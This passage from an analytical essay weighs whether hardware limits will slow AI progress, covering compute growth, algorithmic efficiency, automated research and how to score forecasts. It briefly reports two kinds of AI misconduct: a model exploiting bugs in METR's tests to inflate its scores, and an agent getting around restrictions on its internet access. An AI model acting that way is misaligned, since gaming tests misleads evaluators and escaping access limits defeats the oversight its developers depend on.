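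These examples show that the same amount of compute has become much more useful over time. They are weaker evidence about how much further a leading laboratory could get if its compute stopped growing.

### Is the transformer close to optimal?

Dettmers expects algorithmic progress to slow because he thinks the transformer is close to physically optimal. Gundlach and colleagues' results partly support him. Their modern transformer includes years of refinements, yet its exponent is barely larger than the early version's. Researchers have changed many details of the design but haven't found another improvement as large as the switch from the LSTM.

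But the same results explain why a better design could be hard to recognise. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was modest in very small models and became enormous only in large ones. A design better than the transformer might look no better, or even worse, in a small experiment. Researchers would have to test it at a scale few can afford, so the failure to find one so far is only weak evidence that none exists.

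If the transformer had been the last big improvement, we might expect progress to have slowed after 2018. Ho and colleagues looked for a slowdown in their 2024 data and found, if anything, a slight speedup. This doesn't rule out a shortage of new ideas, because the transformer's growing advantage could have hidden one.

Even if Dettmers is right about the transformer, it doesn't follow that algorithmic progress is nearly over. A design can use a chip almost perfectly and still learn little from each example. Reasoning models, better data and distillation all improved AI without replacing the transformer, so he would also have to show that these sources of progress are running out.

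### Removing one source of growth at a time

Genewein and colleagues round the growth of effective compute down to 10 times a year, so a thousandfold gain takes three years. If chips stopped getting better value, the rate would be 10 ÷ 1.5 = 6.7 times a year and the gain would take 3.6 years. If spending stopped growing as well, the rate would be 6.7 ÷ 2.5 = 2.7, and it would take 7 years. (The earlier table gave slightly shorter times because it used the unrounded rate of 11.25.)

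The 7 years assume that algorithms would improve just as fast without more compute. If a share *s* of their progress depends on growing compute, the time becomes

**years = 7 ÷ (1 − *s*)**

Forethought's article gives one estimate of *s*, using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Between 2017 and 2025, algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but it would have doubled only every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. About 46% of the doublings therefore depended on growing compute, which raises the 7 years to 13. The published paper's figure of 88% would raise the 7 years to 59.

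This table repeats the calculation for faster rates of algorithmic progress. It shows the years to a thousandfold gain if physical compute doesn't grow at all:

| Share of progress that needs growing compute | 2.7× a year | 6× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 3.9 | 3 |
| 46% | 13 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 88% | 59 | 32 | 25 |

The 88% row is probably too pessimistic. The figure comes from treating the transformer's whole gain as dependent on scale, but the transformer was already about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at 2017 compute levels, so it would have helped even if compute had never grown again. Using 88% for the future means assuming that nobody will find another improvement of that kind.

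The 46% row could be too optimistic for a related reason. Nearly all the progress that remained at fixed compute came from the switch to the transformer, and the next decade may not bring a similar discovery. But Forethought also points out that larger experiments may reveal methods that nobody could have noticed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. If compute stopped growing today, researchers would still have far more than that, so they might find such methods faster or slower than in the past.

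The columns for 6 and 10 times a year are even less certain, because they include gains from better data or later training, and nobody has measured how much those gains depend on scale. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning depends strongly on scale, since a model has to succeed sometimes to learn from success. Flat spending would also limit researchers' experiments, which could slow progress in every column.

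A sceptic who thinks a thousandfold gain would take 20 years without growth in compute has to believe that about 65% of algorithmic progress depends on scale if the underlying rate is 2.7 times a year, or about 85% if the rate is 10 times a year. Both shares lie between the two estimates, so present evidence doesn't rule out such a delay. But the delay would require chips and spending to stall at the same time, and spending is still growing quickly.

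## Judging whether automated research is limited by hardware

The shortest timelines assume that AI will speed up the search for better algorithms. If AI researchers outperform the best human ones by the end of 2027, as Lifland and his colleagues expect, past rates of algorithmic progress will be a poor guide to what follows. Sceptics reply that hardware would hold the new researchers back:

1. Finding better algorithms takes experiments, because nobody can tell from theory alone which ideas will work.
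2. Experiments need chips.
3. Extra researchers, human or artificial, can't make up for missing chips.

If all of this is true, a million AI researchers sharing today's chips would spend most of their time waiting for results. Nearly everyone agrees that research needs chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. People disagree about whether researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, for example by choosing experiments better or learning as much from smaller ones. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* adds a second limit, which is that training each new generation of AI could take months. It predicts that both limits will slow progress but says researchers could plausibly work around them.

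Dettmers argues that self-improving AI would only fill gaps in its abilities. A METR test that Cunningham and colleagues describe partly supports him. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Human work cost roughly $2,500 in labour for each 1% speed-up, and its returns fell much more slowly. However, the agents seem to have run short of ideas rather than chips, so a better model might do better on the same hardware. The result also comes from a single run.

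### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the gain when only part of a project gets faster:

**overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (*u* + (1 − *u*) ÷ *s*)**

Here *u* is the share of the original time that stays the same, and *s* is the speed-up of everything else. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI can speed up 80 days' worth of the work. Even if AI does that work instantly, the other 20 days remain, so the project can run at most five times as fast.

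| Share of the work automated | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2× |
| 80% | 5× |
| 90% | 10× |
| 96% | 25× |
| 99% | 100× |

The software entrepreneur Steve Newman used this law to criticize *AI 2027*. As AI speeds up coding, the work it can't do takes up a larger share of the total time, so a very large speed-up requires nearly every part of research to get faster.

The reply is that AI also learns to do more of the remaining tasks. Tadepalli (2026) models this mathematically in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He measures ability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Using the lengths of 96 METR tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. If AI had already automated 80% of research, three doublings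 would leave 1.3% for people and raise Amdahl's limit on speedup from 5x to about 76x. At the pace METR has measured since 2023, one doubling every 131 days, that would take 13 months.

The estimate depends on METR's tasks being typical of research. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, each doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work, and the limit after three doublings is about 15. The reply also works much better for human tasks than for hardware. If a team spends 30% of its time waiting for training runs it can't shorten, AI can speed up the team's work by at most 3.3 times, however many tasks AI learns to do.

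### Whether researchers can replace chips

Amdahl's law treats the parts of a project as fixed. But a team with more researchers could design its experiments more carefully and run fewer of them. Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula for how much output a mix of inputs yields. With equal weight on chips and researchers, a common version is

**research output = (½ × chips^*r* + ½ × researchers^*r*)^(1 ÷ *r*), where *r* = 1 − 1 ÷ σ**

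The number σ is the elasticity of substitution. If chips get 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use about σ% more chips per researcher. (When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of chips × researchers.) The next table shows how much output rises when the number of researchers grows and the number of chips doesn't:

| Elasticity | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers | Highest possible gain |
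|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× | 2× |
| 0.9 | 2.9× | 17× | 512× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3× | 266× | no limit |

The inputs are substitutes if the elasticity of substitution is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case the scarce input eventually stops progress. The strict form of the hardware objection is that the elasticity is 0. A weaker form, that it is below 1, is much easier to defend but allows a large speed-up before the limit matters. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes and disputes Epoch AI's version of the objection. Epoch says that a software-driven acceleration could last only until compute became the bottleneck, and that it knows of no good estimate of when that would be. It expects some complementarity because other industries show it.

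Even a low limit would affect timelines. Suppose chips limit AI to doubling the speed of algorithmic progress. At the rates used earlier, a thousandfold gain in effective compute would then take 2.1 years instead of 3. If spending stopped growing and chips stopped improving, the same gain would take 7 years with algorithms improving at their old rate, or 3.5 years if AI doubled that rate.

### Two estimates from the same companies

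In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year, with estimates of headcount, pay, GPU rental prices and training compute. They looked at how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to pay.

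Their baseline model combines labour with raw compute and gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. Their alternative replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models, and gives −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value in the sceptics' strict case.

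The estimates conflict because compute became much cheaper relative to pay, while experiments at the frontier became more expensive. As compute got cheaper, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, which is what we would expect if they were using it in place of people. Frontier experiments became more expensive because the largest models grew faster than compute got cheaper. If compute becomes ten times cheaper and a frontier model needs 100 times as much of it, an experiment at the frontier costs ten times more. Companies that spend a growing share of their budgets on something that is getting more expensive probably can't do without it, so in the alternative model the same spending makes experiments and labour look like complements.

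The answer affects whether progress can keep accelerating when AI supplies the labour and the stock of chips is fixed. If the elasticity is above 1, it can, provided that research effort outpaces the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If the elasticity is below 1, research effort reaches a limit, and progress could keep accelerating only if each discovery made later ones so much easier that human researchers alone could set off an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

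Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute at every company. The estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its compute for experiments suggests a very different ratio. Using the wrong ratio would bias both results only if the true ratio changed. The bias would be worst for the alternative model, because a constant ratio means that the number of frontier experiments never changed. The baseline result also fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices another way, which changes the finding from substitutes to complements.

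In an online discussion of the work, Whitfill agreed that the elasticity might change over time. If it started above 1 and later fell below 1, progress could accelerate for a while and then fizzle out.

### How much compute past discoveries took

Another way to test the objection is to look at the experiments behind methods that developers now use. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 improvements to the main stage of training used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for each original paper. About half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or on eight H100s. The experiments for the original transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight GPUs, less than a ten-millionth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

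Nine of the 36 needed almost no arithmetic, because they were faster ways to do the same calculation and nobody had to train a whole model to check them. Some still needed a lot of hardware. Testing ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, took a negligible number of operations but required the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

Barnett's data also bear on whether experiments have to keep pace with the largest training runs. Excluding discoveries that needed almost no arithmetic, the compute used per discovery grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the largest training runs grew about fourfold. Experiments therefore became smaller relative to the models they were meant to improve. If the trend continues, the typical discovery of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. The largest data centre of May 2026 could run 760 experiments of that size at once.

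However, the sample leaves out much of the compute that research uses. It covers published successes, so it misses failed experiments, and it counts only the paper that introduced an idea, not later tests on larger models. It also omits reinforcement learning and the secret work of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Half of the discoveries needed little compute, but their share of progress could be different, because the count gives a minor refinement the same weight as the transformer. The transformer itself took little compute to invent, but its advantage over older designs is large only in large models. The sample is therefore good evidence that small experiments can produce important ideas, but weaker evidence that a company could pick the right ideas without tests that use a lot of compute.

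Researchers might also adapt to a shortage. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that many recent methods work best at large scale because the field expected compute to keep growing. People or AIs with a fixed supply of chips would have more reason to look for methods that improve small training runs. Nobody knows how well that would work, since no leading laboratory has had to try it.

### Forecasts that make compute the limit

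Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what follows if the hardware objection is right. In their model, a system's time horizon depends on its effective training compute, and algorithms improve only through experiments that use compute. Extra researchers make no difference, which rules out an explosion driven by software alone. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so the model implies

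**growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of compute**

If compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon halves too. Under OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028, AI that can do month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For AI that succeeds 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

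They also tried two changes to the model. Adding human labour to research made little difference, with halved compute growth cutting growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Assuming diminishing returns to extra compute lengthened the delays, so that AI that can do week-long tasks would arrive seven years late instead of two.

Whitfill and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because two quantities can rise together without one limiting the other. More training compute lengthened the time horizon at about the same rate in both families, as their forecasting model predicts. But this comparison only tests the effect of training compute, so it doesn't test the claim that algorithmic research depends on compute alone. More recent evidence counts against that claim. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023,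 compared with every 196 days since 2019, and METR found that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the recent speed-up at Anthropic. The forecast is most useful as an estimate of how much a compute slowdown would matter if AI contributed little to research.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, assumes AI can help with research and treats hardware as a separate limit on what companies can run. He compares how much each improvement helps research with how much harder it makes finding the next one. When the help outweighs the added difficulty, gains grow from one development cycle to the next. Within a single research approach, the ideas eventually run out and the gains fade, much as Dettmers expects. A new approach could start the process again.

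His hardware scenarios differ in headroom, which is the compute available when software is good enough for AGI, divided by the compute AGI needs. He assumes that superhuman AI needs 100 times as much compute as AGI and that effective computing capacity grows about 28% a year. Without hardware limits, the software in this scenario takes 11.8 years to get from AGI to superhuman AI. His assumptions imply these delays:

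| Headroom | Delay to AGI | Years from AGI to superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | 11.8 |
| 2 | none | 15.6 |
| 0.75 | 1.2 years | 18.4 |

Burtsev chose these values as illustrations, and his assumed growth rate is far below the recent one. If capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, a headroom of 0.75 would delay AGI by about four months and superhuman AI not at all. Hardware matters more when software improves quickly. In his fastest scenario, software advances from AGI to superhuman AI in less than six months, but even with a headroom of 8, companies would need 12.5 times more capacity, which would take 2.8 years to build if capacity grew 2.5-fold a year. Someone can therefore expect AGI soon and still think hardware will prevent a sudden jump beyond it.

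### What AI adds to research now

Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much AI would have to help for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure AI's ability with Epoch's index of test scores, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. In their model, each extra point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

To estimate the actual figure, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. The two models are 16 points apart. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, a gain of 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. The fourfold figure is probably too high, because staff judged their own productivity and because faster staff don't speed up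 research that is waiting for chips. On this evidence, the feedback loop wasn't sustaining itself in September 2026. But the benefit per point seems to be rising, so an average over 16 points may understate what the latest models add.

Tadepalli asks whether the loop would eventually sustain itself if past trends continued. In his model, AI has to take over new research tasks fast enough, and the compute needed to run each AI researcher has to fall fast enough, because they all share a fixed stock of chips. He estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and the threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration is 2. When he varies the uncertain inputs, the acceleration happens in 49% of simulations, though he warns that this is not a probability. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves. The acceleration happens in none of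 the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. He also leaves out the compute that experiments need, which amounts to assuming that the main hardware objection is wrong.

AI now seems to help choose experiments as well as run them. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Better choices are one way labour could replace chips. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months, so it evidently thinks their help is worth some of the chips it could have used for experiments.

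In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, but that it had not seen a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Amdahl's law may explain this, since research would go only 1.35 times as fast if that 26% took no time and nothing else changed. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. The figures are also hard to check, because Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. Tadepalli notes that the company sorted its research into 378 kinds of task but published only the totals.

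METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, about 1.9-fold, is well above 1.35. If AI caused most of that, as METR guesses, it must also be speeding up work that it doesn't lead. A near doubling without a matching jump in compute growth is hard to reconcile with an elasticity of 0. It is compatible with an elasticity of 0.5, at which research output can at most double if the chips are fixed. A speed-up well beyond twofold without faster growth in compute would be much stronger evidence against the hardware objection.

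## Agreeing on evidence that would change each side's mind

How much a result like METR's should change someone's mind depends on what they expected beforehand. A result favours one view over another only if it was more likely under that view. Suppose a laboratory uses ten times as much compute on its next model, and the model sets a record. Dettmers believes in scaling laws, so he would expect the record almost as confidently as Fu would. If a sceptic gave it a 90% chance and an optimist 95%, the record is only about 1.06 times as likely under the optimist's view, and neither has much reason to change their mind.

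Now suppose the laboratory gets the same score with last year's compute. Someone who thinks algorithmic improvements are nearly exhausted might have given that a 15% chance, while someone who expects algorithms to keep improving severalfold a year might have given it 60%. The result is four times as likely on the second view, so both people should move toward that view.

The comparison has to include the compute a model uses to answer, as well as the compute used to train it. According to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, more than two thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from giving them longer to think.

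### Working an update

Let "long timelines" mean that AGI arrives after 2040, and "short" that it arrives by then. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

**new odds of short timelines = old odds × (chance of the result if short ÷ chance of the result if long)**

A sceptic who is 80% confident in long timelines has odds of 1 to 4 on short ones. A result four times likelier under short timelines raises the odds to 4 to 4, so the sceptic is now at 50%. An optimist who gives long timelines 30% starts with odds of 7 to 3. These become 28 to 3, which leaves long timelines with about 10%. More results of the same strength would have these effects:

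| Results so far | Sceptic's chance of long timelines | Optimist's chance of long timelines | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 30% | 50 |
| One | 50% | 10% | 40 |
| Two | 20% | 3% | 17 |
| Three | 6% | 1% | 5 |

They still differ after the first result because it multiplied both people's odds by the same number, so the optimist's odds are still 9.3 times the sceptic's. That difference comes from everything else the two believe, such as how much computing a brain does or how often past trends in chips have ended. They can reach agreement by explaining those reasons to each other or by waiting for more results, as long as the results are independent. Three records that all come from one new training method count as little more than one.

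Anyone who treats the experiment as a test must be willing to change their mind after a failure as well as after a success. Suppose the laboratory tries and fails to match the score with last year's compute. That result was 85% likely if the sceptic is right and 40% likely if the optimist is right, so both should become more confident in the sceptic's view, the sceptic rising to 89% and the optimist to 48%.

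They should write down these chances before they see the result. Suppose the sceptic decides afterwards that the result was only 1.5 times more likely under short timelines. The sceptic then moves to 73% while the optimist still moves to 10%, which leaves them further apart than before.

METR's report on Anthropic shows how one finding can be strong evidence on one question and weak evidence on another. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says it made him much more inclined to expect AI to automate its own research soon. It only slightly changed his view on whether chips will limit what follows, because someone who expects chips to become the limit a little later would also have predicted the reported speed-up. He adds that people who doubt AI caused the speed-up still can't ignore it, because if progress has become faster for some other reason, research effort must be producing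 more than they thought.

Zvi complains that many people who revised their timelines after the report should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing a similar pace. He has a point, but a company's claims about itself are weaker evidence than an outside group's findings. People who had discounted those claims had good reason to revise their timelines once METR largely confirmed them.

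### Indicators to watch

Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing concrete triggers in advance, such as AI independently completing software projects that take several weeks, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would require revising the assumptions behind long timelines.

The table below does the same for the hardware dispute. It uses Epoch AI's index of test scores, the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose top score has recently risen by about 14 points a year. It also uses METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI is better value. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR measured this for six models on the public contest to train NanoGPT faster and got horizons between $0 and $3,300.

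| Points towards | What to measure | Where to look | Threshold | By the end of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | Computing per dollar at fixed precision | Epoch AI's chip data | Rises at least 30% a year on average after 2027 | 2029 |
| Shorter | Best ability without more training compute than Grok 4 or longer thinking | Epoch AI's index and compute estimates | Rises at least 7 points a year for two years | 2028 |
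| Shorter | Budget up to which AI is better value than people | METR's expenditure horizon | $100,000 on three different kinds of task | 2028 |
| Shorter | Research speed-up caused by AI | Outside assessments such as METR's | Twofold for a year at two companies, without faster compute growth | 2028 |
| Longer | Ability after compute growth slows | Epoch AI's index and chip data | Rises less than 7 points a year for two years | 2031 |
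| Longer | Training time for a fixed result on fixed hardware | NanoGPT contest records and similar small-scale tests | Falls less than 20% a year for two years | 2028 |
| Longer | New AI computing added each year | Epoch AI's chip and data-centre data | Falls two years running while chip rents rise | 2030 |

The thresholds are judgements, set between what a sceptic and an optimist would expect. Two people using the table should adjust the thresholds until both agree that crossing one would change their views.

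Computing per dollar directly tests Dettmers's claim about GPUs, but it shouldn't change anyone's timeline much, because chip improvement is the smallest of the three sources of growth in effective compute. The indicators of ability at fixed compute, and of ability after compute growth slows, are stronger evidence because they test much more directly whether AI can keep improving without more hardware.

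The chip-rent condition distinguishes a hardware shortage from a loss of investor interest. Both would delay AI, but only a shortage would show that hardware was the obstacle. If factories or power grids can't keep up with demand, rents will rise. If investors stop paying for data centres, companies will add less computing and rents will fall.

The NanoGPT contest is useful because everyone uses the same hardware. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. But contestants could run out of improvements to one small model while researchers still find plenty for larger ones, so other tests are needed too.

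### Dettmers's forecast after a year

Dettmers gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years", and in December 2025 he suggested that Google's Gemini might signal a plateau. He called the year's gains from scaling "not impressive".

AI progress did not plateau in 2026. The top score on Epoch AI's index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, slightly faster than the previous year's trend. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% by September 2026, though the later score is on a corrected set of problems.

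Models still have plenty of room to improve on some new tests. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark covering work such as chip design, law and finance, on which the best model scored 12%. Low scores on a new benchmark are weak evidence of a plateau, because people who design hard benchmarks pick tasks that current models fail.

METR's time horizons also rose, but the estimates had become too imprecise to show how fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later, which implies a doubling every three months. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At 5 hours, the doubling time would be eight months, slower than the long-run trend. At 66 hours, it would be about six weeks.

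METR's tests include too few long tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks were meant to take a person 16 hours or more. Cheating is another problem. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the tests, for example to reveal what a hidden test would check, more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. The model's horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

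*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. AI models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. But models had improved at this work in a year, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for newer ones such as Opus 5.5.

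The one-year version of Dettmers's forecast was wrong, and nobody can score the two-year version until December 2027. His reasons may still be right, because most of these records came with more compute, and he expects more compute to help while companies can afford it. The results are stronger evidence against his remark about a plateau than against his claim that hardware will end the growth.

Evidence also weakened a related hardware argument. 80,000 Hours explains that analysts had come to expect slower progress because laboratories couldn't keep increasing the time models spend thinking without many more chips. Its later episode, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, lists evidence that longer thinking had mattered less than people believed.

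Sceptics' past claims about software have a mixed record. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents a debate in which the sceptic objects that nobody has shown how reinforcement learning could raise a model's underlying abilities. Reinforcement learning has since driven large gains in coding and mathematics. Patel also complained that no sceptic had predicted that models would get as good as GPT-4 without really understanding anything. Sceptics who offered that explanation only after seeing the result shouldn't get credit for predicting it. Patel's own forecast, a 70% chance of AGI by 2040, is still unresolved.

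In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. He also predicted that AGI wouldn't arrive in 2026 or 2027. If he is right, he should get only a little credit, since someone who expects AGI in 2030 would have made the same prediction.

### Scoring a forecast about energy

Jacob Cannell made a more precise forecast in late 2021 in a comment on a LessWrong post about Moore's law. He gave a 65% chance that standard AI chips would do about ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance of a hundredfold gain. The post's author was more pessimistic.

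*The pace of progress 4 years later*, a follow-up by the same author, includes an estimate made with the AI model Claude. It put the gain so far at about 2.9-fold for 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, and extrapolated it to roughly 8-fold by 2028. The extrapolation agrees with Epoch AI's measured trend of 40% a year, since 2.9 × 1.4³ is also about 8. A hundredfold gain would take nearly 14 years at that rate, so it almost certainly won't happen by 2028.

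Whether Cannell wins on the tenfold gain may depend on what counts as an operation. Nvidia's GB300 does six times as many 4-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. If a 4-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one, the gain since 2021 is already about 17-fold. That reading is defensible, because Cannell had expected much of the improvement to come from circuits for low-precision arithmetic. Better terms would have fixed the precision at 16 bits and specified a baseline, such as the 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule that Epoch AI's *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* gives for an H100.

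Forecasters often score probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Cannell scores (1 − 0.65)² = 0.12 if the tenfold gain happens and 0.65² = 0.42 if it doesn't. For the hundredfold gain, he will almost certainly score 0.01. Two forecasts are too few to judge him on, but 50 would give him a track record.

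The same retrospective contains a better result for hardware sceptics. The chip industry's roadmap had scheduled one step in shrinking transistors for 2028, and a later edition moved it to 2033. On-chip memory was also shrinking very slowly. Yet the speed of AI chips had risen so much that the author couldn't pick out the effect of smaller transistors. A correct forecast about transistors could therefore have led someone to a badly wrong forecast about AI hardware.

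### Short timelines that ran late

Optimists have missed dates too. The AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the forecast pace. At that pace, a milestone set for two years after publication would take about three. Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, moved his median forecast for an automated coder to late 2029, then began moving it earlier again in 2026. By November, Mother Jones quoted him as saying that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, seemed to be coming in 2027 "after all".

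Whether progress is still behind the scenario depends on the measure. Zvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic puts progress several months ahead of the scenario. In Naam's data on real work at OpenAI, progress is far slower than the scenario predicted. Both could be right, because AI can speed up research by doing many short tasks even if it can't do long ones alone.

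According to Naam, influential forecasts imply that by 2027 AI will complete tasks that take people years. If the longest real tasks that AI completes at OpenAI and Google at the end of 2027 are still ones that take people days, those forecasts will clearly have failed, regardless of benchmark results.

Kokotajlo changed his mind in response to new evidence, which isn't a fault in itself. But a forecaster whose median moves by two years and then back should put a wide range around it. According to Zvi, METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up either, so forecasters have erred in both directions. As Sarma and colleagues point out, no long-range AGI forecasts have resolved yet, so nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI.

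### Pauses, saturated tests and secret compute

Several events could trigger the indicators for reasons unrelated to hardware. The clearest examples in 2026 were training pauses, which companies made because of safety concerns, not because they had run out of chips or ideas. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, the company said it would pause other training of its most capable models. Anthropic also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

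Short pauses hardly affect the measurements. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a two-week industry-wide halt would reduce progress by about half a point. A six-month halt would reduce it by seven points, which would look just like the slowdown that sceptics predict. Many short-timeline forecasts, including the one from Lifland and his colleagues, assume that nobody deliberately slows down, so a long pause wouldn't show that they were wrong.

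Release decisions cause a similar problem. If a company keeps its best model to itself, or a government blocks its release, public models show less progress than developers have actually made. The Decoder noted that the US government was blocking Anthropic's Mythos 5 when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Zvi, someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress hadn't sped up, apart from one jump with Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic's internal models made the acceleration visible.

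Benchmarks also saturate. Sarma and colleagues say that leading ones often do so within two years, after which even a much better model can't score much higher. An index that keeps adding harder tests avoids part of this problem, but it has to use statistics to compare scores from different tests.

The hardest obstacle is secrecy. Laboratories rarely say how much compute they used, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a gain came from better methods or more chips. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. It estimates an overall speed-up of about twofold, with a range of 1.3 to 3. The indicator in the table requires a twofold speed-up, so we can't tell from this evidence whether Anthropic has reached it.

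Anthropic has a similar threshold. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company has promised extra security and monitoring once AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic said it hadn't reached that point. In September, METR (2026) asked two questions about Claude Opus 5.5: whether using it would now dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. A model's test results can help answer the first question, but only records from inside the company can answer the second.

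### Writing a bet that still works

Ruth and Karim, the chip designer and AI researcher who looked for a double crux earlier, could avoid most of these problems with a conditional bet. Ruth thinks ability will stall when compute growth slows, and Karim thinks algorithms will keep it rising. They agree on these terms:

1. **Condition.** The bet starts after the first calendar year from 2027 to 2030 in which the world's AI computing capacity grows less than 1.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's estimates from chip sales. If no year qualifies, nobody pays.
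2. **Question.** Karim wins if the top score on Epoch AI's index rises by at least 20 points in the two years after that year ends. Otherwise Ruth wins.
3. **Models.** Only models that an outside group has tested count, including unreleased ones. If the group finds cheating, it must count those attempts as failures.
4. **Pauses.** If OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind stops training its most capable models for safety reasons, or because a government orders it to, the deadline moves back by the length of the stop. Overlapping stops count once. If the stops add up to more than a year, the bet is off.
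5. **Changes to the index.** If Epoch AI replaces the index, they use its successor. If it stops publishing one, a judge they have both named decides.
6. **Stakes.** The loser pays the winner $500.

The condition uses chip sales, so no laboratory has to disclose its compute. The two-year window allows for the delay between installing chips and finishing the models that use them. The 20-point threshold is about 70% of the recent pace, which leaves room for some slowdown.

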